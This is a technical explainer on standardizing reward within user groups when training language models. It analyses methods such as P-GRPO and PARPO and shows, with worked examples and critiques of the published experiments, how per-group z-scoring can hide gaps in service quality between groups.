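# Standardizing reward within user groups: how to tell a difference in preference from a gap in service quality

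## What standardizing reward within a user group removes

Developers of AI assistants score a language model's answers and use the scores to train or evaluate the model. Some developers rescale the scores separately for each user group, a set of people grouped by demographics, language or clustered behaviour, so that every group has an average score of zero and the same spread. This can help a model learn from people whose average scores are very different. It also removes the differences in average score between groups, so a group that gets poor answers can look the same in the data as one that gets good answers.

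### Reward and the z-score

Such a score is usually called a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines reward as a single number for how desirable an action or state is. For an assistant, the action is an answer. The number can come from a user's rating or from an automatic check, such as testing whether a calculation is correct. Often it comes from a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements how to score answers.

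Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of training on reward. As Lambert describes it, developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers earn more reward. The most common kind of reward model turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers the first. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

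Per-group standardization converts each raw reward into what statisticians call a standard score or z-score:

z = (r − m) / s

An answer's standardized reward is z = (r − m)/s, where r is the answer's raw reward, m is the mean raw reward of the user group it served, and s is the standard deviation of that group's raw rewards, which measures how widely they scatter around the mean. An answer with z = 1 lies one standard deviation above its group's average.

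The word "group" has a second meaning in this literature. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes several answers (64 in the paper's experiments), and the algorithm subtracts the mean of their rewards from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This is the same formula used to standardize reward within user groups, but a "group" in GRPO is a set of answers to one prompt. "Completion batch" is a clearer name for that set, since a user group consists of people.

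### Two user groups with means of 0.8 and 0.3

In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) describe a training method that standardizes reward by user group. Their example has a majority whose mean reward is about 0.8 and a minority whose mean is about 0.3. Suppose that reward runs from 0 to 1, that the majority (A) and the minority (B) have each received five answers, and that the standard deviation is 0.1 in A and 0.2 in B.

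| Answer | A, raw | A, standardized | B, raw | B, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.65 | −1.5 | 0.00 | −1.5 |
| Second lowest | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.20 | −0.5 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Second highest | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Highest | 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |

B's highest-reward answer has a standardized reward of (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.20 = 1.5. An average answer scores zero in both user groups, although its raw reward is 0.80 in A and 0.30 in B. Standardizing can also reverse comparisons between the groups. B's highest raw reward, 0.60, is below A's lowest, 0.65, but after standardization B's answer scores 1.5 and A's scores −1.5.

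Anyone who kept each user group's mean m and standard deviation s can restore the table exactly, because r = m + s × z. The standardized columns alone are not enough, since they fit means of 0.8 and 0.3, means of 0.3 and 0.8, and two equal means of 0.5. Standardizing preserves the order of the answers within each user group and the relative distances between them. In real data the two standardized columns would rarely be identical, as they are here, but each would still have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. In the method of Wang and colleagues, the training program has to store a running mean for each user group anyway, so the 0.5 gap is lost only if nobody saves those means.

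### Four explanations of B's low mean

Any of four causes can produce B's five raw rewards. There may be a service-quality gap, where B's answers serve its members' purposes less well than A's answers serve theirs. B's members may rate answers more harshly. B may have a lower attainable ceiling, meaning that even the best feasible answer would earn a lower reward because B's wishes or tasks are harder. Or there may be scorer error, where the reward model, judge or metric marks B's answers wrongly.

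| Explanation | A story that yields 0.00, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60 |
|---|---|
| Worse answers | B's members write in a dialect that the model handles badly, and they rate its poor answers accurately. |
| Harsher scale use | B's answers are as good as A's, but B's members give an answer of quality q a rating of 2q − 1.3, so 0.80 becomes 0.30. |
| Lower attainable ceiling | B's members ask specialist questions on which no feasible answer could earn more than 0.60. |
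| Scorer error | B's members are as satisfied as A's, but a reward model misreads their writing and turns 0.80 into 0.30. |

All four stories give the same standardized column, from −1.5 to 1.5. This happens whenever a scorer turns quality q into a + b × q, with b above zero, because subtracting the mean cancels a and dividing by the standard deviation cancels b. The raw rewards don't reveal which story is true either, but they do show a gap that needs explaining. After standardization, B also looks like a user group with no gap.

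All four are plausible. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested language models on the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, and every model family did worse on the second version. Across nine open models, the change of dialect lowered accuracy by about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.2 or less for typing noise and translation. These problems have correct answers, so differences in taste or marking habits can't explain the loss. It is a gap in service quality, but a gap of three percentage points would not by itself lower a mean from 0.8 to 0.3.

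Scale use is how a person turns a given experience into a score. One part of it is a rater's systematic tendency to score low or high, which *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automatic essay scoring, calls *severity*. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people rate AI answers with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 that the raters never saw. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are less comparable between people than rankings are.

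The same person can also rate inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in the PRISM data in which one person scored the same answer to the same prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. The search included only differences of at least 15 points, so the 44 cases do not show how common such inconsistency is, but they do show that a rating is not a direct measure of the person's experience. Random inconsistency of this kind mostly averages out over a large user group, but a shared habit of harsh marking does not. That habit violates what psychometricians call measurement invariance, the property that people with the same experience respond alike whatever their group.

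Wang and colleagues are referring to the attainable ceiling when they call preferences "easy" or "hard". In their example, people who like concise answers are easy to please, while people who want highly technical, specialized answers give consistently lower reward. That is plausible, but a low mean fits this explanation no better than the other three. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) offers some independent support. It approximated the preferences of demographic groups with weighted combinations of models and found that "very conservative" was consistently the hardest political ideology to match. Among religious groups, the hardest was Protestants in one wave of data and agnostics in another, which suggests that the difficulty depends on the questions as well as the people.

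A ceiling also depends on what counts as feasible. If no current model can satisfy B, but one could with a modest amount of new training data, then much of the apparent ceiling is a gap in service quality that nobody has tried to close yet.

The cleanest evidence of scorer error again comes from Yang, who gave ten reward models the same problems with the same correct answers and changed only the dialect of the problems. A scorer that measured only meaning would give both versions the same reward, but eight of the ten gave them different rewards on average. The effects were small, and their direction depended on the task. Algorithm problems earned more in Standard American English, while logic and planning problems earned slightly more in African American Vernacular English. Scorer error can therefore raise or lower a user group's mean reward, depending on what its members ask.

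The four causes can act together, and they can offset one another. A user group of generous raters who receive bad answers might average 0.8 too, so equal raw means do not establish equal service. Unequal means are hard to interpret even when the difference is statistically solid. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries about emotional support from AI. On all three measures, including perceived benefit, respondents in the United Kingdom gave the highest average ratings and respondents in the Netherlands gave the lowest. These averages could mean that Dutch users get less out of these systems, expect more from them, or avoid the top of a five-point scale.

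### Where a preference difference fits

Two user groups have a preference difference when they want different things from an answer, whether or not they get them. This difference does not lower either group's reward by itself, so it is not a fifth explanation of B's low mean. If A wants brief answers, B wants detailed ones, and the model gives each group what it wants, both can average 0.8.

A preference difference lowers B's mean only through one of the causes already described. The model may give B the brief answers that suit A, which serve B's purposes less well. Detailed answers may be harder to write well, which lowers B's ceiling. Or a reward model that learned mostly from A's judgements may give detailed answers low scores even when B's members like them, which is scorer error. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests for this error with pairs of answers that are equal in general quality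 and differ only in how well they fit one user's needs. Current reward models struggle to pick the better-fitting answer. So even if B does have different preferences, that doesn't settle whether B is well served.

The size of such differences is uncertain. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, one model fell seven places in the ranking when only participants in Asia were counted, and another rose seven places when only participants in Africa were. Part of this may be because people in different regions asked about different topics, and the models differ in skill across those topics. But individuals still disagreed when the prompts were nearly identical, such as "Does God exist?".

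In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the same participants two years later. Each participant talked to a model tuned on their own past ratings and to one tuned on everyone's ratings, without knowing which was which. The individually tuned model did only marginally better. This is a reason to be cautious about attributing a gap of 0.5 to taste, but a weak one, because the researchers tried only one method of individual tuning, on one small model, and that method may have missed preferences the participants really had.

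### Three uses of the numbers

Standardizing rewards within each user group removes the group means. This can be sound for updating a model but misleading for comparing how well the groups are served or for deciding where to focus effort.

Updating the model requires knowing which answers to make more likely for a given kind of user. B's answer at 0.60 is a better example to learn from than B's answer at 0.30, whether harsh marking, hard tasks or poor service lowered the whole set. Standardization keeps this order, but it doesn't correct a scorer that gets the order wrong. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) lists cases in which reward models reversed their choice between two answers when the text was in African American Language. Standardization preserves such an error, and the model then learns to prefer the worse answer.

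Comparing how well user groups are served requires each group's average reward before standardizing. After standardizing, every group's average is zero however well or badly it is served, which a reader could easily mistake for equality. Wang and colleagues train on standardized reward but avoid this problem in their evaluation by comparing user groups on plain accuracy and reporting the gap between the best-served and the worst-served. A single raw average for the whole population can also hide poor service to one group. In a simulation with the PRISM ratings, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* compared letting 100 white Americans choose a model for everyone with letting a representative sample of 100 people choose. Letting the white Americans choose appeared to do better for the population as a whole but left non-white people worse off.

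To decide where to put effort, a team needs to know each group's reward level, the cause of the gap between the groups, and how far each group's average is from the highest attainable reward. If B's members merely mark harshly, work on the model will not fix anything. If the reward model misreads them, the reward model needs repair. If the answers are poor, the case for improving them depends on how much better they could be. With an attainable ceiling of 0.60, B's average answer could gain 0.30. With a ceiling of 0.95, it could gain 0.65, more than four times the 0.15 that A's average answer could gain under the same ceiling. Standardization sets both averages to zero, so a team that set its priorities by the standardized rewards would have no reason to look at B first.

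## How and why training methods standardize reward by user group

Per-group standardization entered language model training as a change to GRPO, the algorithm that standardizes reward within a batch of completions. The changed version uses the mean and standard deviation of the user group instead of those of the batch. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation have very different effects on what a model learns.

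### GRPO's advantage formula

GRPO is a policy gradient method. The model answers a prompt, a scorer gives the answer a reward, and the training program adjusts the model so that well-rewarded answers become more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. The number that sets the direction and size of the push for each answer is its advantage. GRPO samples G answers to one prompt and gives the i-th answer, with reward R_i, the advantage

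Â_i = (R_i − μ_G) / σ_G

where μ_G and σ_G are the mean and standard deviation of the G rewards. (Programs add a tiny constant to σ_G to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose an automatic checker passes two of eight answers to a math problem. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO also clips large changes in an answer's probability and penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model.

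If all the answers in a batch earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for right-or-wrong rewards this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's chance of passing and G is the number of answers in the batch. With eight answers and a pass rate of 0.1 or 0.9, that is 43% of batches.

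### Personalized GRPO

Wang and colleagues, at Apple, call their variant Personalized GRPO, or P-GRPO. It samples answers in the same way but computes the advantage as

Ã_i = (R_i − μ_p) / σ_p

Here p is the user group, and μ_p and σ_p are the mean and standard deviation of all rewards for that group since training began.

Storing every past reward would take ever more memory, so P-GRPO uses an algorithm that B. P. Welford published in 1962. It stores only three numbers per user group: a count n, a mean μ and a sum of squared deviations M. For each new reward r, the program adds one to n, computes the difference d = r − μ, adds d/n to μ, and adds d × (r − μ) to M, using the new μ. The standard deviation is √(M/(n − 1)). For group B's five rewards from the earlier example (0.00, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60), the running mean is 0, 0.10, 0.17, 0.225 and finally 0.30. M ends at 0.20, which gives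 a standard deviation of 0.22. The earlier example gave 0.20 because it divided the sum of squared deviations by n instead of n − 1.

A standard deviation computed from a handful of rewards is unreliable, so P-GRPO has a warm-up phase that lasts until n reaches a minimum. Wang and colleagues describe this phase in two ways. In one passage, the program records the warm-up rewards and computes the statistics from them. In another, it uses the statistics of the current batch, which could amount to ordinary GRPO. The difference matters most for small user groups because they take longest to reach the minimum.

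P-GRPO's advantage is related to GRPO's by simple algebra. Since R_i − μ_p equals (R_i − μ_G) + (μ_G − μ_p), dividing by σ_p gives

Ã_i = (σ_G / σ_p) × Â_i + (μ_G − μ_p) / σ_p

This is Corollary 3.1 of the P-GRPO paper. The first term is GRPO's advantage, rescaled. The second term is the same for every answer in the batch. It is positive when the batch did better than usual for the user group and negative when it did worse. Wang and colleagues describe this second term as a signal of the group's progress.

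Their case for the method starts from the "easy" and "hard" preferences described earlier. A moderate reward from someone who is hard to please may indicate a real success, and training should treat it as one. They argue that GRPO treats all rewards as if they came from one population, which pulls the model towards the dominant preference and weakens the signal from preferences that are rarer, noisier or less variable. They present P-GRPO as a remedy, and in that sense as a way to make training fairer.

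The method rests on three stated assumptions: user groups have different preferences, their rewards have separable distributions, and the program has each user's group label. None of these addresses why the distributions differ. If B's mean is low because the model handles B's dialect badly, P-GRPO will treat that mean exactly as it would if B's users were harder to please.

Other methods standardize by category for similar reasons. *ReCal* (2026), which trains a system to route questions to different language models, standardizes advantages within each dataset so that datasets with large rewards don't dominate training. *Stratified GRPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a search agent and compares its attempts only with others that have the same structure, such as the same number of searches. Standardizing removes each category's mean reward. This harms nobody when the categories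 are datasets, but when they are user groups, the mean may be the only sign that some people are getting bad answers.

One part of the designers' case doesn't match their algorithm, because their listing samples each batch of completions for one prompt and one user group. GRPO therefore never compares an answer for a minority user with an answer for a majority user. That comparison would arise in a method that standardizes over a whole training batch containing many users' prompts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that reinforcement learning programs typically standardize this way, but GRPO doesn't.

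### Why subtracting a group's mean changes little

Suppose the model gives a member of B a detailed answer with probability 0.4 and a brief one with probability 0.6, and that detailed answers earn 0.5 and brief ones 0.3. One parameter controls the choice. A policy gradient method multiplies each answer's reward by the rate at which the logarithm of its probability rises with the parameter. In the standard setup that rate is 0.6 for the detailed answer and −0.4 for the brief one. The expected update is therefore

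0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.048

which makes detailed answers more likely. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.38 first changes the two rewards to 0.12 and −0.08, and the expected update is still 0.048. Subtracting 0.80, the mean of a completely different user group, also gives 0.048.

This result holds for any subtracted number that doesn't depend on the answer. Adding a constant to the reward pushes the probability of every answer in the same direction, and because probabilities must sum to one, the pushes cancel on average. GRPO departs from this slightly because the batch mean includes the reward of the answer itself. Bay and Yearick show that this only scales the expected update by (G − 1)/G, where G is the batch size, or by seven eighths for a batch of eight. The second term in the P-GRPO decomposition restores the missing eighth and otherwise averages to zero, so it's a weaker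 progress signal than P-GRPO's designers suggest.

Subtracting a suitable mean reduces noise. If a program pooled equal numbers of answers from group A (mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.1) and group B (mean 0.3, standard deviation 0.2), the variance of the rewards around the pooled mean of 0.55 would be 0.0875. Of this, 0.0625 comes from the gap between the groups and is unrelated to which answers are better for whom. Subtracting each group's own mean instead leaves a variance of 0.025. Zhu and colleagues prove this decomposition for their own categories. It is a good argument for P-GRPO over a pooled method, but not over GRPO, whose mean for each prompt removes the same gap.

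None of this holds when the subtracted number depends on what the model wrote. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) subtracts each recommended item's average over many users from that item's reward, and classifies this as a change to the reward because the model chooses the item. The model also chooses the number of searches in *Stratified GRPO*. The expected update that Zhu and colleagues derive improves the attempts within each category but has no term that rewards switching from a poor category to a better one. User groups avoid this problem as long as the model's answers can't change a person's group.

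### Why dividing by a group's standard deviation changes more

The same theorem applies with user groups in place of search categories. The expected update is a sum over groups, each weighted by its share of the prompts divided by σ_p, the spread of its rewards. If two groups have equal shares of the prompts, the one with half the spread has twice the weight.

In the running example, σ_p is 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B. If the groups are equally large, a change to the model that raises A's mean reward by 0.01 and lowers B's by 0.015 reduces the raw average, so training on raw reward would discourage it. In standardized units, A gains 0.1 and B loses 0.075, so training on standardized reward would encourage the same change.

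Whether this is a fault depends on why B's spread is wider. If B's members use more of the rating scale for the same experiences, dividing by 0.2 is the right correction. If B gets erratic answers, some useful and some useless, the spread is part of the poor service, and the division gives B less weight because of it. Random errors in the ratings or the reward model also widen the spread. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces the weight of noisier clusters, and regard this as suitably conservative. A user group that gets uniformly bad answers has a narrow spread and gains weight. Division can therefore help or hurt a badly served group, depending on the spread of its rewards, regardless of their mean.

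Standardization therefore can't remove a low group mean's influence on the update, because the mean had no influence before. Ordinary training on raw reward counts a gain of 0.01 the same whether the group's mean is 0.3 or 0.8. An objective that gave priority to the worst-off group would need the raw means on a scale comparable across groups, which a reward model trained only on comparisons doesn't guarantee.

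Standardizing reward by user group can hide a gap in service quality in two places. One is the weights, where unreliable service looks the same as wide use of the rating scale. The other is the decisions people make from standardized averages, such as which prompts to collect more of, when to stop training and which version of the model to release.

### The example with three pass rates

Wang and colleagues support their claim about suppressed groups with a worked example (Example B.1 in their appendix). Three user groups have pass rates of 0.9 (easy), 0.1 (hard) and 0.5 (moderate), and each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0. For a group with pass rate ρ, GRPO's advantage is about √((1 − ρ)/ρ) for a pass and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)) for a failure. The average absolute advantage is 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)), which is 0.60 for the easy and hard groups and 1.00 for the moderate one. They conclude that GRPO suppresses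 the easy and hard groups and that P-GRPO corrects this.

P-GRPO corrects nothing in this example. The formulas hold when batches are large and every prompt in a user group has the same pass rate. Each batch then has the same mean and standard deviation as its group, which are 0.1 and 0.3 for the hard group. Both methods therefore give a pass in the hard group an advantage of 3 and a failure an advantage of −0.33. P-GRPO's average advantage sizes are also 0.60, 0.60 and 1.00, so any correction has to come from something outside the example.

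Small batches may be one reason P-GRPO helps. With eight answers per prompt, 43% of the batches in the two extreme groups have identical rewards. These batches provide no training signal under GRPO, but P-GRPO can still compare their rewards with the group's history. Averaged over all possible batches of eight, the size of GRPO's advantage drops to 0.42 for the extreme groups and 0.93 for the moderate one, while P-GRPO's figures stay at 0.60 and 1.00. P-GRPO therefore raises the extreme groups' signal from 45% to 60% of the moderate group's, which partly corrects the imbalance. Larger batches would have the same effect. By Bay and Yearick's calculation, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 needs 22 answers to reach 90% of its large-batch signal.

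The methods also differ when prompts vary in difficulty, though not necessarily as their designers intend. Take a user group in which half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.9 and half have a pass rate of 0.1. The group's mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so P-GRPO gives every pass an advantage of 1 and every failure an advantage of −1. The average size of the advantage is 1.00, compared with 0.60 under GRPO with large batches, but much of it comes from a component that all answers to a prompt share, which cancels out in the expected update. If one parameter controls the pass rate on each prompt, the expected update is 0.18 under P-GRPO and 0.30 under GRPO. The measure that Wang and colleagues use can therefore increase while learning slows down.

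GRPO's division by each question's standard deviation gives very easy and very hard questions more weight than they would have without it, but still less than moderate questions. Liu and colleagues found the first effect and the P-GRPO paper describes the second, which is why the two seem to conflict. In the one-parameter case, the expected update without division is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. This is 0.09 at a pass rate of 0.1 and 0.25 at 0.5, so the harder question gets 36% of the moderate question's weight. Division changes the update to √(p(1 − p)), or 0.30 and 0.50, which raises that share to 60%. *DisCO* (2025) derives the same square-root curve and, like the P-GRPO paper, objects to the low weight at the extremes.

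### Predicting the next film

The main test of P-GRPO uses MovieLens-1M, a dataset of about a million film ratings from 6,040 users. Wang and colleagues turned it into a multiple-choice task. The model sees a short description of a user, such as a man aged 25 to 34 who works as a programmer, and a list of films the user recently watched, then picks the film the user watched next from four candidates. The other three are random films the user hadn't watched. A standard clustering algorithm sorted the users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation. These groups are demographic, so calling them preference groups assumes that taste follows demographics.

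This design is useful for studying service gaps because it checks predictions against users' recorded film choices. A difference in accuracy between clusters therefore can't come from some users rating more harshly than others. The model may be worse at predicting some clusters' choices, or those choices may be harder for any model to predict.

Wang and colleagues' table of competing methods gives results for Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. Its p-values come from tests against GRPO.

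| Method | Gap between best and worst cluster | Accuracy | p-value for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.1247 | 0.7190 | – |
| Stratified GRPO | 0.1120 | 0.7366 | 0.085 |
| VPL | 0.2320 | 0.7531 | 0.054 |
| P-GRPO | 0.1130 | 0.7566 | 0.009 |

Variational Preference Learning (VPL) infers hidden preference variables for users. It nearly matches P-GRPO's accuracy but has twice the gap. Wang and colleagues call P-GRPO the most equitable method, though Stratified GRPO has a marginally smaller gap in this table. The table shows P-GRPO gaining nearly four percentage points in accuracy over GRPO, but the paper's text and its chart of accuracy by number of candidate films show a gain of about two (65.77% against 63.79%), so the two sets of figures aren't interchangeable.

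The evidence for higher accuracy is stronger than the evidence for a smaller gap. A gain of 3.76 points with a p-value of 0.009 implies a standard error of roughly 1.4 points over the whole test set. For a cluster with a tenth of the test items, the standard error would be about three times as large. The gap was only 1.2 points smaller with P-GRPO than with GRPO, well below the standard error for such a cluster.

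A second table shows what happened when the researchers varied the number of clusters.

| Clusters | Gap between best and worst cluster | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.7299 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.7522 |
| 10 | 0.113 | 0.7566 |
| 15 | 0.102 | 0.7520 |
| 20 | 0.069 | 0.7566 |
| 25 | 0.094 | 0.7612 |
| 30 | 0.169 | 0.7467 |
| 50 | 0.269 | 0.7409 |

With one cluster, P-GRPO standardizes every user's reward against the same history, so it makes no use of user groups. Yet the gap was 0.101, smaller than the 0.113 in the headline setting with ten clusters. A single cluster has no best and worst, so the 0.101 must come from some other division of the users, which the account of the experiment doesn't include. Wang and colleagues emphasize the smallest gap, 0.069 at twenty clusters, which was also the best number of clusters by a separate measure of cluster quality. They attribute the large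 gaps at thirty and fifty clusters to clusters with too little data. If they measured each gap over the training clusters, chance would also widen the gaps at thirty and fifty, because accuracy varies more in small clusters and extreme values are more likely when there are more clusters.

In a third experiment they replaced a growing share of the cluster labels with random ones. Reported accuracy fell steadily, from 0.7566 with correct labels to 0.7516, 0.7428, 0.7393 and finally 0.7203 when all labels were random. This is the best evidence that the labels matter. The corresponding gaps, 0.113, 0.117, 0.120, 0.187 and 0.184, are harder to explain. When all labels are random, every cluster is a random sample of the same population and has nearly the same mean and standard deviation. P-GRPO should then behave as it does with one cluster, as its designers observe, but the gap was 0.101 with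 one cluster and 0.184 with random labels. Either the gaps refer to different divisions of the users, or the measure can move by about 0.08 for reasons unrelated to the method, in which case most of the differences in gap between these settings mean little.

It's also unclear how the group statistics could produce the gain in accuracy. If a correct prediction earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a cluster at 70% accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.46 and one at 81% has 0.39, so P-GRPO would weight the second only about 17% more. Yet going from one cluster to ten raised accuracy by 2.7 points. Larger differences between clusters early in training and chance may both have contributed.

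The researchers could see all of these gaps only because they computed them from raw accuracy. If they had averaged standardized reward instead, neither VPL's gap of 0.232 nor P-GRPO's gap of 0.113 would have appeared. Their ethics statement recommends that practitioners evaluate preference groups separately.

The other experiments concern writing. On invented song reviews by seven personas, P-GRPO raised the overlap in words with the reference reviews from 0.6075 to 0.6267 for Qwen3-8B. The researchers also had two language models compare P-GRPO's texts with GRPO's, using three versions of the instructions. P-GRPO won between 50.1% and 56.0% of the comparisons on descriptions of the next song a listener would play, and between 67.3% and 75.0% on book reviews. In the main version of this test, it won in every cluster. This is good evidence of improvement within each cluster, but win rates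 don't measure whether one cluster gets worse texts than another. General knowledge changed little. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, moved by at most 0.06 points for Qwen3-8B and fell by at most 0.60 for the smaller Gemma-2B.

### When a star rating is the group label

The book reviews come from Goodreads. The dataset has no demographic information, so Wang and colleagues used each review's star rating, from one to five, as its group label. The prompt also includes the rating, as in a request for a two-star review of a given book. The label describes the review rather than the reader, so someone who gives one novel five stars and another two stars is in two different groups.

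Standardizing by star rating is harmless for this task because the stars record what a reader thought of a book, and nothing the model writes can change them. Standardizing just lets the program compare attempts at negative reviews with one another.

The result would be very different if a company did the same with ratings of its own assistant. The one-star group would consist of users who were dissatisfied for any reason, and the program would compare each answer they received with the average for that group. If the rating were also the reward, everyone in a group would have the same reward, so the standard deviation would be zero and the model would learn nothing. If the reward were a related score, with a mean of 0.2 among one-star users and 0.9 among five-star users, standardization would set both averages to zero. The model would then get no reward for the change when an answer turned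 a one-star user into a five-star user. Subtracting a group mean does change what the model learns in this case, because the model's own behavior determines the group label.

Less obvious labels could have the same flaw. For the song descriptions, Wang and colleagues clustered people by their listening histories, which the model had not influenced. But clusters built from past conversations with an assistant might partly reflect its past failures. For example, people who got bad answers to difficult questions may have stopped asking them, and their cluster would then look like people who prefer simple questions. Labels that exist before a person uses the service, such as language, are less prone to this problem.

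### Keeping quality and preference apart

P-GRPO uses a single reward. *From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method with two, called PARPO (Personalized Anchor Reward-Decoupled Policy Optimization). It trains agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as calendars and shopping sites. In the paper's example, an agent is asked to plan a day in Tokyo, where one user would like museums and another anime. A generic reward scores whether the plan is sound, and a personal reward scores whether it suits the user.

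The separation builds on *GDPO*, a method for training on several rewards at once. (Wang and colleagues compare P-GRPO with an unrelated method that is also abbreviated GDPO.) *GDPO* shows that when GRPO standardizes a combination of rewards, an accurate but wordy answer and a brief but wrong one can get the same advantage. Standardizing the rewards separately before combining them preserves the difference.

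PARPO's quality track is ordinary GRPO applied to the generic reward. For the preference track, the program keeps a running mean m and variance v of each user's personal rewards, and recent rewards count more than old ones. Zhang and colleagues call this record an anchor, a word that has a different meaning in the study of measurement. The program subtracts from each personal reward the baseline

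b = max(batch mean, m − γ√v)

and divides by √v, where γ is a constant that the developers choose. The final advantage is a weighted sum of the two tracks.

The formula keeps this baseline from falling too far below the user's history, although the accompanying text says it keeps the baseline from rising too far above it. Suppose m is 0.3, √v is 0.2 and γ is 1, so the baseline can't go below 0.1. If a batch averages 0.5, the baseline is 0.5. If a batch averages 0.05, the baseline stays at 0.1 and an answer with the average reward has an advantage of −0.25. A batch that is unusually bad for this user therefore counts as bad, which it wouldn't under GRPO. But because the limit comes from the user's own past, it takes effect when service gets worse, not when service has been poor from the start. Whenever the batch mean is above the limit, the preference track centers rewards exactly as GRPO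 does and differs only in dividing by the user's long-run spread. Users with erratic rewards then get less weight, as they do in P-GRPO.

Tracking generic and personal reward separately makes a service-quality gap easier to detect than using one track, because a team can compare user groups on each. The team has to save the raw rewards to do this, since PARPO also standardizes the quality track within each batch, which sets its average to zero. A group with low generic reward is probably getting poor plans, whatever its tastes. A group with high generic reward and low personal reward may have unmet wishes, wishes that are hard to meet, or a preference model that misjudges them. A generic score can also miss what a user group needs most, and a language model scoring the plans can misread some groups.

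Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ETAPP, a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks with 16 invented users. With a four-billion-parameter model, their full system scored 0.771 overall on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing PARPO with GRPO lowered the score to 0.723. Keeping the separate tracks but removing the running user records gave 0.725, so nearly all of the benefit in this test depended on the records. In their theoretical argument against GRPO, however, they assume that it pools rewards across users, which it doesn't do when each batch belongs to a single user's prompt.

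The same experiments suggest that the tracks may not separate quality from preference cleanly. Language model judges also scored personalization alone, from 0 to 5. Dropping the preference track reduced this score from 4.23 to 3.75, as expected, but dropping the quality track reduced it almost as much, to 3.77. The main results are averages over all users, so they don't show whether any of the 16 users got worse results than the rest. In the human evaluation, which covered only 20 tasks, 15 experts preferred the full system's answers to those of three other systems.

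## When reward levels can be compared across groups

An analyst has to know whether the rewards for groups A and B are on the same scale before asking why A averages 0.8 and B 0.3. That depends on the kind of reward. The gap may mean nothing if the rewards come from a model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers, but if they come from pass/fail tests, it is a real difference in pass rates, whatever its cause.

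### What choices between two answers reveal

The usual reward model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability of choice, is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are a user's rewards for two answers to the same prompt, the user picks a with probability

P = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Adding a constant c to both rewards gives

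exp(r(a) + c) / [exp(r(a) + c) + exp(r(b) + c)]
= exp(c) exp(r(a)) / {exp(c) [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]} = P

Each choice involves one user and one prompt, so c can differ across users and prompts. If a member of B picks a detailed answer over a brief one 73% of the time, the rewards could be 1 and 0, 101 and 100, or −9 and −10.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), there is a unique solution only if the analyst imposes a constraint, such as making the rewards sum to zero, and the comparisons link all the items to one another. If the analyst makes each user's rewards sum to zero, every user has a mean of zero before any standardization. The linking condition always fails between users, because no one compares an answer's value to a member of A with its value to a member of B. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the same problem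 for subject matter. If people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

A neural network trained on everyone's choices still gives every answer a score. The choices constrain the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, but the average score for that prompt depends on arbitrary details of training. If groups A and B ask different questions, their mean scores can differ for this reason alone.

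The unit of reward is arbitrary too. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that judgements contain random noise with a particular shape and a scale of one. A more general version is P = σ((r(a) − r(b))/τ), where a larger τ means less consistent choices. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) points out that multiplying the rewards and τ by the same number leaves every probability unchanged.

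Suppose the detailed answer is worth 0.2 more than the brief one to both groups, but τ is 0.1 in A and 0.2 in B. A's members then pick it 88% of the time and B's 73%. An analyst who sets τ to one for both groups will estimate a difference of 2 for A and 1 for B, as if B cared half as much. The analyst can't tell from the choices whether B's preferences are weaker or less consistent.

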